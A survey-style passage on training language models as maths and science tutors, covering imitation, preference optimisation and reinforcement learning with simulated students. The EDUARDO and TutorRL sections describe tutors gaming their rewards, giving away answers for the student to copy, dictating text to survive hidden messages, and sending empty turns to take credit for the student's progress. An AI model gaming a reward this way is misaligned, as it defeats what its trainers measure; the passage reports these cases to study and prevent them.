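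A tutor should ask a question before explaining when a pupil has made an attempt, the likely errors need different help, and the working doesn't show which error the pupil made. If the working already shows the error, or every likely error calls for the same explanation, the pupil's answer wouldn't change the help, so the tutor should explain straight away. It should also do so if the pupil has never met the method or can't begin. If the cause is still unclear after the pupil has answered one or two questions, the tutor should stop asking and show a worked example.

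A tutor can still diagnose after explaining. It can explain borrowing, ask the pupil to say in their own words what happens to the 5, and then set 71 − 34. A pupil who answers 37 needs no further diagnosis, while one who answers 43 or 47 shows the tutor what to work on next.

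## Training models to tutor

A tutoring prompt works only if someone writes it and the model keeps following it. Training changes the model itself, so the model may tutor well even when a student opens an ordinary chat and types "help". Researchers can also use training to study why models explain too soon, by changing what a model imitates or is rewarded for and seeing whether it explains less.

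Developers can train a model on examples of tutoring, on comparisons between better and worse replies, or on how well a simulated student does after the conversation. Each method has changed how models tutor, but researchers have mostly checked the results with raters or other models, and seldom with real learners.

### Imitating tutors

The simplest method is to collect tutoring dialogues and train a model to predict the tutor's next message. *CONVOLEARN* (Sharma, Pea and Subramonyam, 2026) provides 2,134 dialogues for this purpose. Over 300 American schoolteachers wrote the tutor's messages, and a language model played a middle-school pupil with questions about earth science. The researchers asked each teacher to practise particular skills, such as helping a pupil analyse an error. For example, if a pupil asked why the dinosaurs disappeared, the researchers wanted the tutor to ask what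 ideas the pupil already had before mentioning an asteroid.

They trained a small open model, Mistral 7B, on 1,250 of the better dialogues. Another 31 teachers then rated short conversations from this model, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, without knowing which model had produced each one. On a five-point scale, Mistral averaged 3.49, Claude 3.56 and Gemini 3.82. The gap between Mistral and Claude was not statistically significant, but Gemini was significantly better than Mistral.

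So a small model can match the manner of a much larger one after training on about a thousand examples. But the teachers didn't rate Mistral before its training, so their scores can't show how much the dialogues improved it. The conversations also began with a pupil's question rather than a wrong answer, which makes them weak evidence about how the model handles errors.

Some evidence suggests that the dialogues reflect good teaching outside the experiment. The researchers trained another model to score the dialogues, then ran it on transcripts of real maths lessons. Its scores correlated weakly (up to 0.26) with expert observers' ratings of the same teachers.

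This result fits the idea that models explain because most of the text they learned from is explanatory. Sharma and colleagues cite research that traces poor teaching to models' shared pretraining. But if training on 1,250 dialogues can change how a model responds, earlier training on ratings could have done so too, and the experiment can't distinguish between these causes.

They also acknowledge that imitation teaches "surface form rather than pedagogical purpose". A model may learn to ask "How did you get that?" because teachers often ask it, without learning when the answer would be useful. TeachLM likewise learned to keep its turns short well before it learned to find out about the student.

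Imitation can also make a model worse at the subject it teaches, as SocraticLM's lower problem-solving score suggested. Adak and colleagues cite an earlier finding that training on student-tutor dialogues made models less factual and worse at reasoning. Xu and colleagues cite the same work and attribute the decline to imitating students, since a model that learns to write like a student also learns the student's mistakes.

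Training only on the tutor's messages, as Sharma and colleagues did, should avoid that problem. But good tutors rarely write out complete solutions, so a model trained this way may get too little practice at producing them. One remedy is to mix tutoring dialogues with the model's ordinary training material.

### Training a model to follow teachers' instructions

Google took that approach with LearnLM. It trained the first version, in May 2024, on a fixed collection of tutoring examples. Schools and companies then told Google that they couldn't agree on one ideal tutor, because the right behaviour depends on the student's age, the subject and the product. They most wanted a model that would follow instructions such as "do not give away the answer", even when a student tried to get round them.

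*LearnLM* (LearnLM Team, Google, 2024) describes a change in how the team trained its tutor. Each example conversation now began with a different instruction describing how the tutor behaves in it. The instructions had to be specific, because vague ones taught the model to ignore them. Raters also judged how well replies followed their instructions, and the team used these judgements to train a reward model and then the tutor. The team found this far more effective than training it only to imitate example conversations, because raters could pick up subtle differences in how a model followed an instruction through a long conversation.

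Google trained LearnLM with RLHF, the method that some researchers blame for over-explanation. Here it pushed the model away from over-explaining because Google asked its raters a different question. Since the model learned to tutor when instructed to, Google could also mix the teaching examples into Gemini's general training without conflict. But a student who opens a chat without such an instruction may see little of the benefit.

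To test LearnLM, education experts played learners in 49 scenarios, and other experts compared the transcripts. The experts who read the transcripts moderately preferred LearnLM to Gemini 1.5 Pro, the Google model it was based on, and strongly preferred it to GPT-4o. Those who had played the learners showed no clear preference between LearnLM and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Google's later arena study found a similar split between transcript readers and role-players.

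LearnLM also wrote more than Gemini 1.5 Pro, the model it came from, averaging 174 words a turn compared with 130. Among the role-players who explained why they preferred LearnLM, 34% mentioned whether the tutors gave away answers, compared with 19% of those who preferred another model. So a tutor can write more and still seem to leave more of the work to the student, which is another reason not to judge over-help by length.

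### Comparing replies to a mistake

LearnLM's raters judged whether a reply followed instructions, which may or may not have concerned a student's error. In *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation*, Petukhova, Nguyen and Kochmar (2026) compared replies to wrong solutions. They took 5,878 wrong solutions to maths problems, all written by language models, and had GPT-5 write a good tutor's reply to each. GPT-5 could see the correct solution and the step where the mistake occurred. GPT-4.1 then wrote five worse versions of each reply, each flawed in a different way, while changing as few words as possible. This produced 29,390 pairs of better and worse replies.

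In one problem, a petrol tank goes from ⅞ full to half full after a driver uses 12 gallons. The student correctly writes ⅞*x* − 12 = ½*x*, but after multiplying by 8 gets 7*x* − 96 = 4*x* + 96, with an extra 96 on the right. That leads to 64 gallons instead of 32. These are the replies in brief:

| Reply | What the tutor does |
|---|---|
| Preferred | Asks what equation the student gets after adding 12, and which side gets the +96 |
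| Misses the mistake | Praises the "clever approach" |
| Not targeted | Reminds the student to combine like terms and isolate *x* |
| Reveals the answer | Works through to *x* = 32 |
| False | Confirms that 64 is correct |
| Less clear | Asks much the same questions more vaguely |

The rejected replies have faults such as flattery, generic advice and giving away the answer, each in a separate pair. A model trained on these pairs can therefore learn to avoid each fault, whereas a single overall rating might let avoiding one fault make up for committing another. The preferred reply points to the faulty step but doesn't ask why the student went wrong there.

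The researchers first trained models to imitate tutoring dialogues, including GPT-5's good replies. They then used direct preference optimisation, which adjusts a model to make the better reply in each pair more likely and the worse one less likely. If training has multiplied the probability of the better reply by *a* and that of the worse one by *b*, the main quantity it tries to reduce is:

loss = −*w* ln σ(β(ln *a* − ln *b*))

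Here *w* is the weight of the pair, σ is the earlier function that turns score differences into probabilities, and β was 0.3. At the start, *a* and *b* are both 1, so the loss for a pair with full weight is 0.69. Doubling the probability of the better reply and halving that of the worse one lowers the loss to 0.51. Pairs that differed only in clarity got half weight, because the supposedly worse reply was often just as good.

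Ten researchers and students in language technology compared the models' replies. They preferred the imitation-trained version of Qwen3-8B to the original in 67.6% of comparisons, but preferred the version with preference training to the imitation-trained one in only 35.3%. They could also call two replies equal, so the imitation-trained version didn't necessarily win the rest, but this is still thin evidence that the preference stage helped. The final model beat GPT-5 in 19 of 35 comparisons (54.3%), and raters most often marked GPT-5 down for revealing the answer and leaving the student less to do.

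Automatic checks showed a larger benefit from the preference stage. GPT-5 rated 60% of the imitation-trained model's replies factually correct, compared with 70% for the final model, whose training included 20,000 extra pairs to stop it copying wrong numbers. But when the student's solution was wrong, only 57% of the final model's replies were correct, even though it had been given the right solution. Even good questions would soon confuse students if they referred to numbers the students never wrote.

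One example shows what this kind of training can achieve. In a word problem, Max has eight children. Two of them have five children each, and the others have as many as Max does. A student multiplied 6 by 7 instead of 6 by 8 and, when asked to explain, mentioned subtracting 1. GPT-5 said there was no reason to subtract 1 and worked out the answer. The imitation-trained model asked what we know about how many children Max has. The final model asked about the subtraction: "Why did you do that?" The student's answer would show what they had misunderstood.

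Another sample shows the opposite failure. A student had correctly added up the money from a cake sale, but a version of GPT-4.1 nano with the same kind of preference training asked whether 23 slices meant 23 × $4 or 4 × 23. The question was pointless because both give $92. All the preference pairs came from wrong solutions, so the model may have learned to always query something. Among this model's replies to correct solutions, preference training reduced the share that GPT-5 rated factually sound from 93% to 63%.

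### What raters value when they judge teaching

In *Towards Reward Modeling for AI Tutors in Math Mistake Remediation*, Petukhova and Kochmar (2026) studied which qualities people want in a reply to a student's mistake. Four people with degrees in computing compared pairs of replies and discussed their choices. They agreed that factual accuracy mattered most, followed by identifying the mistake, guiding the student in steps, addressing the core misunderstanding, not revealing the final answer, and clarity.

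The raters' choices sometimes contradicted a scoring system built from similar qualities. For a pupil who said that 6 × 9 + 2 is 99, the system gave 4.55 points to a reply that explained the order of operations and 3.30 to "Great try! What was your first step?", but the raters preferred the question. The explanation was a guess about the error, because a pupil who added first and then multiplied by 6 would get 66, not 99. The question lost points for not saying where the mistake was, although nobody could know that from the pupil's answer.

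So people can value a diagnostic question before they see the learner's answer, if they are judging teaching. This weakens the argument that ratings of single replies must discourage questions. It also suggests that a checklist can penalise diagnosis even if each item seems sensible.

Petukhova and Kochmar trained a small reward model on a mix of scored replies and deliberately improved ones. It ranked 74% of the test pairs the same way people did, compared with 69% for the reward model from *MathTutorBench* and 64% for a much larger general-purpose one. Guessing would give 50%. The test had only 414 pairs, and the raters weren't teachers or pupils.

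### Rewarding the student's success

Reinforcement learning can reward a tutor for what happens after the conversation. The tutor has many conversations with a simulated student, and training makes the choices it made in the more successful ones more likely. Deciding what counts as success is the difficult part.

*The Assistance Dilemma*, in which Macina and colleagues describe a tutor called EDUARDO, explains a problem with the reward used to train TutorRL, an earlier system that Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues introduced in 2025. Two of TutorRL's developers also worked on EDUARDO. After each conversation, TutorRL's simulated student tried the same problem again with the tutor's messages still in view, and the tutor was rewarded for the student's success. If the tutor had said that 52 − 17 is 35, the student could copy the 35 and the tutor would earn the full reward. The developers therefore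 had to add a penalty for giving away answers and balance it against the reward for the student's success. Adak and colleagues describe the same conflict. Pushing for more solved problems led to tutors giving away more answers, while stricter teaching standards reduced the number of problems solved.

Macina and colleagues ran TutorRL with the simulated student they used for EDUARDO. TutorRL gave away the solution in 83% of dialogues, compared with 93% for the model it started from. It had not trained with this student, so the comparison may understate what it learned.

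### Testing the student without the tutor's words

EDUARDO's reward uses a new problem and hides everything the tutor said. Macina and colleagues prepared 8,671 pairs of problems that need the same method but have different numbers or stories. In one pair, the student first learns to find *m*² − 2*m* + 1, given that *m*² − 2*m* − 7 = 0. The quick method is to notice that *m*² − 2*m* is 7, so the answer is 8. The test problem asks for *r*² − 5*r* + 10, given that *r*² − 5*r* − 4 = 0. Its answer is 14, so remembering the 8 doesn't help.

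Training on each pair works like this:

1. The simulated student, Llama 3.1 8B, tries the test problem 16 times without help. The share it gets right is *p*_pre.
2. The tutor and student discuss the other problem for up to 22 turns. The tutor doesn't see the correct answer.
3. The program replaces each of the tutor's messages with "(hidden)" and leaves the student's messages as they are.
4. The student reads what remains and tries the test problem 16 more times. The share it gets right is *p*_post.

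If the student improves, the gain is:

gain = (*p*_post − *p*_pre) / (1 − *p*_pre)

Suppose the student gets the test problem right 4 times out of 16 beforehand and 10 times afterwards. Then *p*_pre is 0.25, *p*_post is 0.625 and the gain is 0.375 / 0.75 = 0.5, or half of the possible improvement. Going from 12 correct to 14 also gives 0.125 / 0.25 = 0.5. Dividing by the possible improvement keeps the tutor from getting a smaller reward when a student already knows most of the method. If the student gets worse, the reward is just *p*_post − *p*_pre, so a fall from 4 to 2 gives −0.125.

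When the gain is positive, long messages reduce the reward. A message of up to 150 tokens counts in full and one of 300 tokens counts half, so a tutor whose messages were all 300 tokens long would get a reward of 0.25 for a gain of 0.5. A similar rule discourages very long private reasoning.

The dialogue must also pass two tests, which Macina and colleagues call gates. Another language model votes three times on each gate, and a dialogue that fails either one gets −0.2, however much the student improved. A dialogue fails the correctness gate if the tutor says something false or leaves a student's mistake uncorrected. It fails the handover gate if the tutor states the answer before the student does, names the key method before the student has tried anything, or leaves the student only arithmetic to do.

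A tutor's reply can fail for giving away the key step even if it is phrased as a question. "What do you get when you factor out *x*?" fails if factoring is the key step, because the tutor has already chosen it. By the same rule, asking "What is 12 − 7?" about 52 − 17 could fail, because the tutor has already done the borrowing.

The student's own messages can still carry the answer into the test. During development, some tutors dictated text for the student to repeat, so that the words remained when the program hid the tutor's messages. Others sent empty remarks and received credit for progress the student made alone. The finished correctness gate rejects dictation and conversations in which the tutor never tries to teach.

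### What each part of the reward did

To find out which parts mattered, Macina and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter version four times, once with the full method and three times with one part missing. They also had *MathTutorBench*'s reward model compare its replies with a human teacher's:

| Training | Simulated gain | Gave away the solution | Reply beat the teacher's |
|---|---|---|---|
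| Full method | 0.25 | 31% | 78% |
| Without the gates | 0.23 | 61% | 65% |
| Tutor's words left visible | 0.24 | 13% (unreliable) | 65% |
| Tested on the same problem | 0.23 | 47% | 56% |

The 13% is unreliable because over a quarter of that tutor's messages were empty and many of its dialogues stopped early, so it had fewer chances to give anything away.

Without the gates, the tutor gave away the answer about twice as often, but the student's gain barely changed. Hiding the tutor's words removed the reward for giving away the answer but didn't penalize it, and Macina and colleagues say that a model doesn't unlearn a behavior that carries no penalty. The gates added one, so a dialogue that would have earned a reward of 0.25 earned −0.2 if the tutor gave away the solution.

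This is good evidence that the reward shapes the behaviour, because changing the reward moved handover from 31% to 61% while the model, the problems and the student stayed the same. But it doesn't show that human ratings created the habit of explaining, because the researchers started with a model that had already been through general training. The result also shows that rewarding learning may not remove the habit, at least when the learner is a language model that does equally well whether it works out a solution or copies one.

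After training with the full method, the 4-billion and 9-billion-parameter tutors still gave away 25% to 31% of solutions, about four times as often as Google's leading models did in the same test. The largest improvement was in a 14-billion-parameter model, which gave away the solution in 98% of dialogues before training and 32% afterwards.

### Which moves the tutor learned

The 27-billion-parameter model gave away the solution in 9% of dialogues in the training environment, both before and after training. A different test showed how its manner had changed. The researchers gave it 100 moments from TutorMoments with the plain prompt, and another model classified what it did:

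| Tutor's move | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Asking guiding questions | 23.2% | 41.4% |
| Asking for justification | 9.0% | 21.8% |
| Explaining | 18.5% | 3.9% |
| Supplying answers | 15.5% | 2.2% |
| Affirming the student | 1.7% | 2.0% |

The tutor also stopped assigning independent work. Each training dialogue covered only one problem, so the tutor was never rewarded when practising alone helped a student do better on later problems. Affirming the student didn't affect the reward, and it stayed about as rare as before. These details are stronger evidence than the overall scores that rewards shape behaviour, because they show the tutor losing a useful habit that wasn't rewarded.

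The drop in explaining is less surprising, since the gates directly penalise much of it. Macina and colleagues are more interested in the rise in requests for justification, which the reward does not explicitly include. A tutor could have avoided handing over the solution by giving hints or analogies instead. The researchers suggest that asking for reasons gets the student to write down reasoning it can use in the test.

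However, the tutor's instructions during training already encouraged this behavior. The tutor was told not to state the final answer first and to let the student choose the method. It was also told that students remember best what they "put into their own words". Part of what the model learned may therefore be to follow these instructions even when they aren't given.

That would still be useful, because most students don't write a tutoring prompt. In one sample, the trained tutor asked the student for the key difference between a sequence that adds 2 each time and one that doubles. The untrained model explained the difference and told the student which option to check.

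But a good prompt achieved about as much as training did. On TutorMoments' measure of avoiding over-help, where 1 is perfect, switching from the plain prompt to the detailed one raised the untrained model's score from 0.52 to 0.81. Training with the plain prompt raised it to 0.76. For suitable rigour, the detailed prompt raised the untrained model's score from 0.31 to 0.60, while training with the plain prompt raised it to 0.44. The model did best with both training and the detailed prompt, scoring 0.86 for avoiding over-help and 0.67 for rigour, though Claude Opus 4.8 with the detailed prompt scored higher on both.

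A tutor can ask more questions without doing more to diagnose the student's error. In another sample, the student had to triple 6 to find the next term in a sequence. The trained tutor asked for the second term, then the rule, then how to get the third term. It could have asked these questions whatever mistake the student had made.

### Students that need different help

Xu and colleagues tried to design a system, Sherpa, in which the tutor could earn its reward only by adapting to the student. Some simulated students accept only one kind of help, such as a plan for the whole problem or a comparison of two methods. If the tutor offers something else or states the final answer, the program blocks the message and the student says what was wrong with it. The tutor earns its reward when the student gets better at the problem they discussed.

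With an untrained tutor, the simulated students solved 49% of the problems. Training the tutor with a student who had no special demands raised this to 52%, and training with varied students raised it to 69%. The tutor therefore learned to adapt much better when the students it trained with needed different kinds of help.

Sherpa seems to contradict EDUARDO on penalties. When Xu and colleagues also deducted points for blocked messages, the tutor's average score for teaching on *MathTutorBench* fell from 79% to 71%, and to 66% with a larger penalty. They argue that judging tutors by fixed rules limits what the tutors learn. The most likely explanation is that Sherpa's program already blocked any message that stated the final answer, so stating the answer could never help the student. EDUARDO had no such block, so it needed a penalty to discourage the tutor from giving the answer.

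High-school teachers also preferred Sherpa's replies to the untrained model's in 80% of judgements, excluding ties. But in those tests, the student had asked for a particular kind of help. Giving a student the comparison they asked for is useful, but a tutor can do it without working out what the student misunderstands.

Sherpa became less accurate at finding mistakes, which suggests that learning to adapt in this way doesn't improve diagnosis. TutorRL's method reduced accuracy more when Xu and colleagues applied it to the same model. Macina and colleagues report that EDUARDO kept its accuracy in diagnosing mistakes. Its correctness gate may have helped, since a tutor fails the gate if it overlooks a student's error.

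### A language model as the learner

EDUARDO's simulated student has an advantage over most others because its mistakes are real. It is Llama 3.1 8B, which can't solve many of the problems, so it doesn't have to pretend to be confused. But it isn't much like a child. Macina and colleagues acknowledge that language models lack people's feelings, limited working memory and developing misconceptions. The student's instructions also stated that it would be tested and that it was best to cooperate with the teacher, which many real students don't do.

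Like the student model in INT-BENCH, Llama can "learn" only from what it reads, which here means its own earlier messages. A tutor therefore does well if it gets Llama to write useful notes. Writing out a method may also help children, but they have to remember it the next day.

The simulated gain is also a crude measure of teaching. Most of the capable tutors produced gains between 0.19 and 0.29. TutorRL and its original model gave away the solution in most dialogues and still produced gains of 0.13 and 0.14. Much of the gain evidently came from the student's own attempts.

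The comparison of EDUARDO's parts is also limited because the researchers trained each version only once, at one size. The difference between 31% and 61% handover is far too large to come from the choice of test problems, but a second training run with a different random seed could have given different figures. The small differences in the student's gain are within the margin of error.

Macina and colleagues did not test EDUARDO with people. Training with one simulated student also risks teaching the tutor to handle only that student's mistakes. EDUARDO may have learned which questions get Llama to write useful notes, but a child who always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger may need different questions.
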